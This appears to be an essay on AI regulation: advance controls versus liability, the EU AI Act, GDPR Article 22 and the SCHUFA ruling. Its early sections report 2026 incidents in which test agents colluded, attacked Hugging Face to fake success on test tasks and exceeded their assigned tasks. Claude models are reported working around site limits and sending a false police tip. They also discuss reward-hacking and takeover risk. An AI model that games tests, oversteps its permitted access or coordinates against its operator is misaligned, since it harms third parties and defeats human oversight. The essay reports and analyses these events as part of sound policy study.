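Developers train a model partly by scoring its work and reinforcing whatever scores well. Christiano argues that this produces models that aim for high scores and will cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate after whom the lectures are named, said when introducing Christiano that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things" (Freedom Bunker, *"That's Terrifying": Godfather Of AI Takes 18-Month Warning To EU Leaders*, 2026).

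In a weak model this habit is a nuisance, but a capable model can base its plans on it. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, the AI safety researcher points out that gathering resources and keeping options open are ordinary parts of planning. Training a model to plan better therefore also strengthens behaviour that could make it dangerous. Christiano worries that future agents will treat people as another obstacle to a high score.

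He also expects AI to do more and more of the research that produces new AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now do about 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

Irving adds that developers who produce a weak model notice and try again, but a serious enough failure of control may leave them no second attempt. The case for advance controls is therefore stronger here than it is for discrimination. The Australian government could repay the victims of Robodebt, however late, but after a takeover no court could make anyone pay, so liability would offer no remedy. Expanding in small steps, as Collingridge's advice suggests, helps only if people can still reverse a step that goes wrong.

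Christiano concedes that he has no model for calculating the risk of an AI takeover and that any figure is a subjective opinion. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance at roughly 50%. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast. In September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. Hinton has put the risk that AI escapes control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, called a 10% estimate from Hinton "not grounded on science".

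The risk could still be large even though, as Huang rightly says, nobody has measured it. Regulators face a harder problem in deciding where to stop, because if the possible loss is large enough, even a faint suspicion could justify holding back any model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) acknowledges that it is difficult to say when a model is dangerous enough to warrant compulsory measures. Its contributors found that capabilities which could undermine human control had improved in tests, but they had too little evidence to tell whether these would lead to a loss of control.

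A later, more sceptical review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds only "weak plausibility" for most components of such a scenario and concludes that regulators should keep monitoring them. The news site Gizmodo noted that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though it thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Christiano's incentives are at least mixed, because he sits on the committee that makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

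### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. A fault in the test made some of the tasks impossible.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fake success on the impossible tasks.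 The agents expected a check for cheating that, as far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never put in place. They joined the attack though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent judged it malicious and stayed out.

The break-in is good evidence that capable agents can act together against their operator's intentions, but much weaker evidence that they want power. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the models seemed to stay focused on their assigned tests and did not pursue independent goals. Christiano thinks the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, but even on his account the agents lacked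 the ambition to take over and did not yet see people as obstacles.

Whether the July attack was a loss of control depends on the definition. The Safety Report reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), and the attack fell well short of that. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

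The attack happened during a test before release, which complicates the case for relying on such tests. The test did show OpenAI what its agents might do before any customer had them, but an outside company suffered the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that takes effect when a company sells or releases a system would not have covered it. If control can fail inside a laboratory, the conditions have to apply earlier, to how the developer isolates and watches a model during testing.

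The public record of the incident has gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studied events from 7 to 13 July, and could not question the main model. OpenAI could redact their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. They also admit that some of their drafting choices were influenced by not wanting to deter companies from inviting outside investigators. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, doubted that such an arrangement should be called independent.

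### What Claude did on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, meaning that a model that could not finish a task as given worked around the restriction instead of stopping. One research model submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy.

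In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal.

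These cases are less alarming than the July attack, but they are better evidence about ordinary use, because Haiku had a harmless task while the July agents were taking a hacking test. Anthropic had been selling Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, so tests before its release had not ruled out this behaviour. Haiku's instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. An examiner working from a list of forbidden actions would have missed the same thing. The disclosure doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because it omits the number of comparable tasks that went well.

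Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That should prevent a repeat during testing, but it also makes the tests less like real use, where many agents have internet access. As in the bias audits, some models can also tell a test from real use, according to the Safety Report. Removing safeguards to find out what a model can do is also dangerous. In earlier cases that Anthropic disclosed, a configuration error had connected models to the internet during tests, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

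### Frequent unfairness and rare catastrophe

Equality advocates and rights bodies look first at what a system is used for, so even a simple credit-scoring formula concerns them, because it may treat thousands of applicants unfairly. People who fear losing control look at what a system can do, whoever uses it. They worry about an agent that, unlike the formula, can alter its own records and recruit other programs, even if its only job is to take a test. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also judges systems by ability. It opposes building agents that can write and run their own code beyond set limits, and prefers systems over which people keep some control.

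The two concerns also require different evidence. An auditor checking for wrong loan refusals has new cases to compare every day, but nobody can calculate an error rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. A loan officer who notices an error a month late can usually still correct it, but a month may be too long to wait if a system is hiding its actions or spreading.

In June 2023 Vestager, the European Commission's digital policy chief, told the BBC that AI might pose a risk of extinction but that the likelihood was quite small. She considered discrimination more pressing, for example when a bank uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage. That was a reasonable view of the chatbots of 2023, which mostly produced text. In February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Safety Report still said that agents could not act alone for long enough to make loss of control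 realistic, though that time was "lengthening rapidly", according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

Those who think the balance has changed can point out that Christiano and Hinton now talk about months. Hinton used to warn that AI might become smarter than people within ten years, and he said Christiano's figure of 18 months terrified him. He was due to pass that warning on to the 27 EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November, at their first summit discussion devoted to AI. Most of the leaders, however, had come to talk about catching up with the United States and China.

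Events have weakened Vestager's reason for treating loss of control as remote, but they have not made discrimination rarer. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* quotes Christiano himself as calling the harms from the recent incidents "very small-scale". Most organisations need not choose between the two concerns, since a bank that tests its credit model takes no engineers away from securing OpenAI's agents. The choice falls mainly to regulators, which have to divide a limited staff between them.

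### One official and 700 agents

If a rule had required an official to review the 70,000 messages and files the July agents sent each other, she would have needed 73 working days, reading one every 30 seconds for eight hours a day. She might also have missed the attack, because an individual message can look harmless when the plan is spread over hundreds of agents.

Companies therefore use AI to search the records, but this has problems too. Anthropic relied on an AI search in its first review of the earlier incidents and missed a set of transcripts containing another incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which would have taken 4,000 people a year to read at a minute each. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Christiano expects people to increasingly rely on AI to check AI, which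 is risky if the checker shares the faults of the system it checks.

Instead of requiring people to approve each step, a rule could give them useful work by making the developer decide in advance what the agents may reach and put someone in charge of watching the whole group, with the power to halt all of them at once. In Baum and Laux's terms, that person would be a switch, not a gate. But she would have to know when to halt the agents, and in July OpenAI didn't know about the attack. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why so many ended then. Limits on what agents can reach are more dependable because they work even when nobody is watching.

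The UN panel wants safeguards to cover the AI and everything around it, but leaves open whether today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand them and plan around them. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, without waiting for an answer, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters.

After Anthropic's October disclosure, the US government said it was requiring AI companies to notify the people their models affect. A duty to notify would not have been enough for the Philadelphia police, because the false tip arrived on 18 July and Anthropic did not find it until 28 September.

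## The case against conditions set in advance

The victims described so far suffered because somebody used an AI system too early or too carelessly. Critics of advance controls point to other victims, who would have been better off with a system that the rules held back. These people are hard to find, because when a patient dies for lack of a diagnostic program, nobody files a complaint about the missing program.

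Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should by default be free to try new technologies and business models without asking officials first. In his view, anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and society can deal with lesser problems as they arise. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that an invention is harmless.

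His main example is the internet. The rules barred commercial use until 1989, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over its predecessor, the ARPAnet, was illegal and antisocial. Nobody could have calculated what the ban was preventing, because web shops and search engines didn't exist yet. The example shows that a restriction can prevent huge benefits without anyone noticing. It is weaker evidence against precaution, since the rule in the handbook reserved the ARPAnet for government business and was not meant to protect the public from a dangerous product.

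In testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Thierer (2025) called Europe's approach "regulate-first" and America's "try-first". He wants Congress to stop individual states from demanding bias audits or impact assessments of AI systems, but to leave states free to act against harmful uses afterwards. He does accept, in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, that AI needs some safeguards, but wants them to be flexible.

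### Harms that nobody listed

Another of Thierer's examples is the genetic testing company 23andMe. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered it to stop marketing its $99 test, fearing that customers would act on false results, for instance by having needless surgery. The FDA allowed a first health report in 2015 and several more in 2017, so people who wanted the reports waited for years. The company's best-known failure came in 2023, when hackers obtained data on about 6.9 million customers, which no check on the test's accuracy would have prevented.

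Critics see the same problem in the AI Act. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) calls the law's claim to be future-proof an illusion. The Commission began in 2020 by tying obligations to the sector in which an organisation uses a system. Then ChatGPT and similar models spread across sectors, and legislators had to add rules based on what a model can do. Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, thinks the Act's list of high-risk uses fails to protect people's rights or give companies certainty, even with a faster procedure for amending it. Cabral would have preferred a general test of what counts as high-risk, which would cover a dangerous new use from its first day but would leave companies to judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

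This objection is strong against anyone who thinks that a clean test result makes a system safe, but much weaker against testing for harms that people already know about. For example, a year before Robodebt was put into use, officials had figures showing that averaged incomes produce false debts. Lenders have known for decades that a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin.

### What a month of delay costs

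Suppose a program that detects blood poisoning early would save 20 lives a month across a country's hospitals, and an official review would delay it by six months. During the delay, 120 people would die whom the program would have saved. There is also a 10% chance that the program has a hidden fault, which would kill 50 people a month for a year before somebody found and repaired it. The review would have a 70% chance of finding such a fault.

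expected deaths avoided = chance of a fault × chance that the review catches it × deaths per month × months until repair

That comes to 0.1 × 0.7 × 50 × 12 = 42. The review causes almost three times as many deaths as it prevents, so the critics are right. But the answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Change to the example | Lives lost by waiting | Expected deaths avoided |
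|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 42 |
| The review takes two months | 40 | 42 |
| The fault lasts three years | 120 | 126 |
| The chance of a fault is 30% | 120 | 126 |
| The program saves five lives a month | 30 | 42 |

Each change makes waiting the better choice, though only slightly in most cases. None is far-fetched. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and a company may be able to do much of the testing during development, which shortens the actual delay. The last row matters most for the systems that worry equality advocates. A model that lets a bank employ fewer loan officers may do little for applicants, so they lose little if it arrives six months late. The case against delay is strongest in medicine. If a fault could never be repaired, as those who fear an AI takeover believe, the harm has no upper limit and the calculation is no longer useful.

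Drug approval gives an idea of real delays. In 2022 European regulators took a median of 430 days to approve a new medicine, compared with 334 days in the United States, according to *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a 2024 report to the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. For the hospital program, those 96 extra days would mean about 63 more deaths. The slower regulator could still be the better one if it caught enough faults in that time to make up for those deaths.

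The example also leaves out the option of using the program during the six-month review and dropping it as soon as the reviewers find a fault. This would save the 120 lives but expose patients for six months to a fault that waiting would have kept out, causing an expected 0.1 × 0.7 × 50 × 6 = 21 deaths. That is a much better outcome than either waiting or skipping the review.

But this result depends on the hospitals actually dropping the program. If they have reorganised their wards around it and don't drop it until the end of the third year, the expected cost rises to 126 and waiting is again the better choice. A company that is already selling its product also has less reason to help the reviewers than one that needs their approval to start. This leverage, which the Robodebt pilot lacked, may be the best argument for requiring a test before launch.

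### Who can afford to comply

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test its accuracy and security. The provider also needs a quality management system and must monitor the product after sale. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's main problems are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. She calls the changes in the 2026 Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks they only gave the EU more time.

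She is right that a later deadline doesn't reduce the duty itself. But the European Union also simplified the documentation for small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones, which is a real change for those firms. Whether the remaining requirements are excessive depends on which of them help find faults. Testing a credit model on people like the bank's applicants can reveal errors, while preparing a long file that no inspector reads only adds expense.

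Draghi's report objects that many EU technology laws dictate business practices in advance to avert risks that may never materialise. It counts about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and concludes that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can bear the cost of complying. The reasoning about fixed costs is sound. If a quality management system costs €300,000 to set up, a provider with 500 customers can recover that by charging each one €600, but a provider with five would have to charge €60,000.

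The report's figures on European weakness are poor evidence against the AI Act specifically. Of 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth over a billion dollars, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, but the Act became law only in 2024. Draghi puts much of the blame on a market divided by national rules, and a single European law could in principle reduce that division. He also wants to spare small companies from rules that only large ones can meet. That would help them compete, but a small company's model can still affect many people, for example if a company with five employees sells a scoring model to a bank with a million applicants.

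A year later, Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, said that the Act's first rules, including its bans, had caused no major complications. He called for pausing the high-risk stage until Europe better understood its drawbacks, and wanted enforcement to rest on "ex post assessment" of what models can do and what risks they have shown. But Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warns that some sensitive systems that reach the market during a pause could permanently escape the law, because it isn't retroactive.

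Estimates of compliance costs vary widely. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is between 5% and 9% of the price. Organisations using the system would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, replied the same year that a small company deploying a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. It expected the Act to cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and to cut AI investment by almost a fifth.

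Much of the difference comes from what each side counted. The €400,000 includes building a quality management system from nothing, though many makers of medical devices or machinery already have one. CEPS, the research institute whose study the Commission based its figures on, objected that the €31 billion estimate applied the highest possible cost to all AI investment, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. But the Commission's low figure is too low for a start-up that has to build everything from nothing. All these figures are forecasts based on a draft of the law, and nobody can check them against actual spending until the high-risk duties apply.

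Companies are less hostile to the Act than this debate suggests. Interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) found broadly positive views of it. Firms liked having common standards across member states, but those with high-risk systems had trouble getting the information they needed to comply, particularly when they built on open-source models. The study recommends more sector-specific rules. Interviews of this kind can't measure how many products were never started.

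The evidence that regulation keeps products out of a market is weaker. ITIF's *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) notes that Meta withheld a new model from the EU over regulatory concerns and that the American start-up Scale AI chose London over the EU for a headquarters. ITIF is a think tank that wants the AI Act rescinded. But the Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone in 2024, and Meta's dispute with European regulators that summer was over whether the GDPR allowed it to use people's posts as training data.

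Draghi cites research showing that the GDPR made data about 20% more expensive for European firms than for American ones. Janssen and colleagues, in a 2022 study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store, found that about a third of the available apps disappeared because of the law and that launches of new apps fell by half. These are the unseen losses that Thierer has in mind. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover far fewer products, so the losses should be smaller, but the study is a good reason to expect some.

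The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the trade-off between digital regulation and innovation a "false choice". She attributes Europe's lag mostly to its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty in attracting foreign talent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites her but argues that the instinct to pass more laws often goes beyond what is justified. The Commission now seems to partly accept both views. Scott (2026) reports in *The EU’s Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, boasted in a speech that 12 simplification packages were saving about €17 billion a year, a total that covers far more than AI. Minutes later, she announced a new law on children's use of technology.

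### Suing afterwards

Critics can also say that AI is already regulated. Thierer quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would to anything else. A lender can't escape a ban on discrimination by using software. But this argument depends on existing law staying in place, and the American credit regulation lost its effects test seven months after Thierer testified.

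The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 when liability works better than safety rules. Companies usually know more about their products' risks than regulators do. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Liability works badly when victims don't sue, or when the company couldn't pay if they did.

Suppose a faulty model costs 1,000 people €2,000 each. If one in five realises what happened, one in four of those sues and half of those win, the company pays 25 people a total of €50,000 for €2 million of harm. It would save money by skipping a €60,000 test that would have found the fault. A court could restore the incentive to test by making the company pay each winner 40 times their loss, but a small company might go bankrupt first. Insurance would normally help, but some insurers began excluding generative AI from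 their cover in January 2026, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026). Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make suing easier. Its two main tools, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage, and presume that the AI had caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) adds that a victim would still have had to prove fault and damage under national law. A recital in the draft also suggested that the directive didn't cover harm from human decisions where AI had only given advice. A bank might therefore have avoided the directive by having a clerk approve every refusal, although in Verfassungsblog's view courts could have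 closed this gap where the clerk relied heavily on the software.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among member states. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records that the Commission decided to withdraw it on 16 July and published the decision on 6 October. Parliament's consumer protection committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries. Her reason is odd, because the withdrawal leaves victims with 27 national systems that already differ.

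The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It treats software as a product, and victims have to prove that a defect caused the damage but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Bauer notes that it also requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, for instance when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In these respects it does much of what the abandoned directive would have done.

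But it covers only personal injury, damage to property that isn't used commercially, and loss of data. Someone injured by a faulty diagnostic program can use it, but someone wrongly refused a mortgage can't, because her loss is purely financial. Nor can an applicant whose only complaint is discrimination. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product went on sale. Critics say advance tests will miss this same kind of harm. The AI Act gives individuals little more than the right to an explanation and to complain to the authorities.

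A borrower who is refused a loan has to rely on national law and discrimination law, and must first suspect that something went wrong. To replace advance controls with liability, Europe would need to revive something like the withdrawn directive and extend it to decisions in which a person takes the last step.

### Between waiting and launching

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision before general release. The AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. Thierer also recommends sandboxes, for industries that the states already regulate, so they have support on both sides of the debate.

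The best evidence comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016, and Cornelli and colleagues, in a 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining it. Investors apparently valued the regulator's attention. The study didn't measure whether customers were safer. A regulator can also supervise only a few companies this closely.

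Staged release, the gradual expansion that Collingridge's advice suggests, suits products that many people could use at once. If a tenth of the country's hospitals had the blood-poisoning program during the six-month review, it would save 12 lives, with an expected loss of about two. That is far fewer than the 120 it could save in all hospitals, but the reviewers would see how it worked on real patients while few hospitals depended on it. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four increasingly large versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. It could have stopped at any stage, though it couldn't have recalled a version that people had already downloaded.

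Companies that launch AI systems early also have to monitor them for faults afterwards. To cut costs, the European Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal would have removed the AI Act's duty to follow a harmonised monitoring plan. This conflicts with Draghi's wish to judge systems by the risks they have shown. If three providers of diagnostic programs each count errors differently, a regulator can't tell which program is failing until patients complain.

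## How European law adopted these arguments

European law began with a ban, a blunter control than testing or monitoring. In 1978 France prohibited certain decisions by computer, when hardly anyone was making them. Legislators have since moved from forbidding automation to requiring companies to design systems that people can oversee. The reasons for control entered the law at different times and places, so someone may have one kind of protection but not another.

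### France's ban on decisions by computer

In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government planned a database, called SAFARI, that would link everything it knew about each citizen through a single identifier. The scandal led to a data protection law. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, writes that the government's draft prohibited fully automated decisions by courts and public offices. Parliament extended the ban to private organisations and also barred courts from using software that merely supported a decision.

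The legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States, a forerunner of scores like COMPAS, and feared that decisions would lose their humane character. They accepted that people are fallible, so their case did not depend on officials being more accurate than computers. They also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially in decisions that required interpreting the law.

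In the early 1990s the European Commission proposed a similar rule for the whole EU, for two reasons. Powerful institutions might judge a person by her "data shadow" alone, leaving her no way to influence the decision. An official might also give a computer's result too much weight because it looked objective. Psychologists call the second problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A ban on fully automated decisions can't solve it, because it arises only when a person takes part.

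The Commission first proposed a ban on automated decisions, without exceptions. The European Parliament added exceptions, and the 1995 Data Protection Directive then required every member state to adopt a rule on such decisions. Authorities rarely enforced these rules. According to the privacy think tank FPF (2022), cases increased only after the GDPR replaced the directive.

### The word "solely"

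The GDPR adopts these arguments in Article 22, which is sometimes called the Kafka provision, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

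The ban on automated decisions was originally meant to protect people from being treated as mere objects, according to *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022). The paper concludes that exceptions have turned the ban into a set of conditions for automating decisions, and expresses doubt that these conditions protect dignity well enough.

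The limit to "solely" automated decisions matters even more. In practice, much automated decision-making supplements human judgement, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that such systems appear to escape the prohibition. Suppose two banks use the same model and each refuses 1,000 people. The first sends the refusals automatically and must offer a human review to anyone who asks. The second pays a clerk a few hours' wages to press "refuse" 1,000 times, and on a literal reading it owes those applicants no review. The data protection authorities' 2017 advice against token oversight helps those applicants only if somebody can show that the clerk never really decides.

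### What the SCHUFA judgment changed

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had turned down a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

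That left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could explain the score but said it had not made any decision, and a lender that had made one could not generally explain the score.

The Court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. An agency in SCHUFA's position must therefore qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22 and give people meaningful information about the logic behind the score. If a national law provides the exception, it must also include safeguards against errors and discriminatory effects. The German court had serious doubts that German law met the conditions.

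The CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This helps people who, like most of those in the Robodebt pilot, never reply to an official letter. But the prohibition doesn't apply when a bank can rely on a contract or on consent, and its customers must then ask for human intervention.

After the judgment, having a person sign off is no longer a guaranteed way to avoid the rules on automated decisions. A court can ask how far that person depended on the score, though it remains unclear how much dependence is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the referring court's description of what lenders do. If one bank follows low scores in 98% of cases and another in 70%, the same score might be a decision at the first bank and only advice at the second, and the scoring agency may not know which. The Court also worried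 that a person dealing with two companies would get an explanation from neither, but this concern is weaker when a bank runs its own model and employs its own clerk.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Under the new wording, a contract could justify automation even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal is part of a wider package on digital law, and EU talks on it will probably last well into 2027.

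### A hiring tool before it goes on sale

Djeffal argues that Article 22 of the GDPR already obliges organisations to build people's rights and interests into the design of an automated system. The AI Act makes a similar duty explicit for high-risk systems, whether they make decisions or only advise. The GDPR still applies alongside the Act, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows only two exceptions, one of which lets companies use sensitive data to look for bias. A rejected applicant who wants a hearing still has to rely on the GDPR, because the AI Act's article on oversight does not entitle her to speak to the overseer.

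The hiring tool that the software company sells to the hospital reads CVs and recommends whom to invite for interview. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as high-risk.

Suppose the tool has an unintended fault: it recommends 24% of applicants who have never taken a long break from work but only 4% of those who have. If 500 women and 500 men apply, and 200 of the women and 50 of the men have taken a long break, the tool recommends 80 women (16%) and 110 men (22%).

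Article 9 of the Act requires the company to manage risk throughout the tool's life by identifying and reducing the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that it can reasonably foresee. This puts the argument from scale into law, since a fault in the tool would reach every customer. The company must also test the tool before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance. That stops it from picking a measure after seeing the results, although it can still choose an easy one at the start. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is too much, and they doubt that the technical standards now in preparation will settle every such question.

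Article 10 comes from the argument about discrimination. It requires the company to examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act stresses this duty for systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, if the hospital hires the people the tool recommends, and the company then retrains the tool on those hires, the tool's penalty for career breaks will look more justified each year.

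Examining the data might reveal that managers used to hire few people with long career breaks. But to see how this affects women, the company has to compare the tool's recommendations by sex. This is fairly easy because sex, unlike ethnic origin, religion and health, is not among the special categories of data that the GDPR protects most strictly.

For those categories, a provider needs special permission, which the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The provider may use such data only as far as strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and it must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also control who sees the sensitive data, share them with no other party, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

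The Omnibus also extended this permission to deployers, so the hospital could test the tool on its own applicants, but it does not have to. This is a weakness because the hospital knows who applies, whereas the company may have tested the tool on CVs from a different city or profession. The ban on sharing also stops the two from pooling applicants' ethnic data, so a good test would probably have to take place at the hospital.

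### Five abilities of an overseer

The oversight duty is meant mainly to catch the errors that the earlier steps miss. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the company must supply the tool in such a way that the hospital's overseer can, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand what the tool can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
2. remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
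3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the tool safely with a button or similar procedure.

Suppose the overseer is a recruiter whose screen shows only the 190 people the tool has recommended. She can overrule it by rejecting one of them, but she can't reinstate any of the other 810. She would have only half of the fourth ability unless the company also showed her the rejected applicants. Even then she would be unlikely to notice the penalty for career breaks, since each low score looks plausible by itself. She would also need to see the totals for men and women. Article 14 does not explicitly require the company to show them, but the duty to let her monitor the tool is a good argument for doing so.

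The second ability reflects a worry the Commission had in the early 1990s. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. While legislators were preparing the Act, the European Parliament cited experiments in which people's reliance gave AI more influence than its designers had intended. The final text leaves out that explanation. The company only has to enable the recruiter to "remain aware" of the tendency and does not have to show that she resists it.

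The duty also falls on the company that provides the system, which is the wrong organisation, or at least not the only right one. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias happens where people use a system, and that its causes include the user's motivation and how the employer organises the work. The company can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides whether its recruiter has one minute or ten to review each CV.

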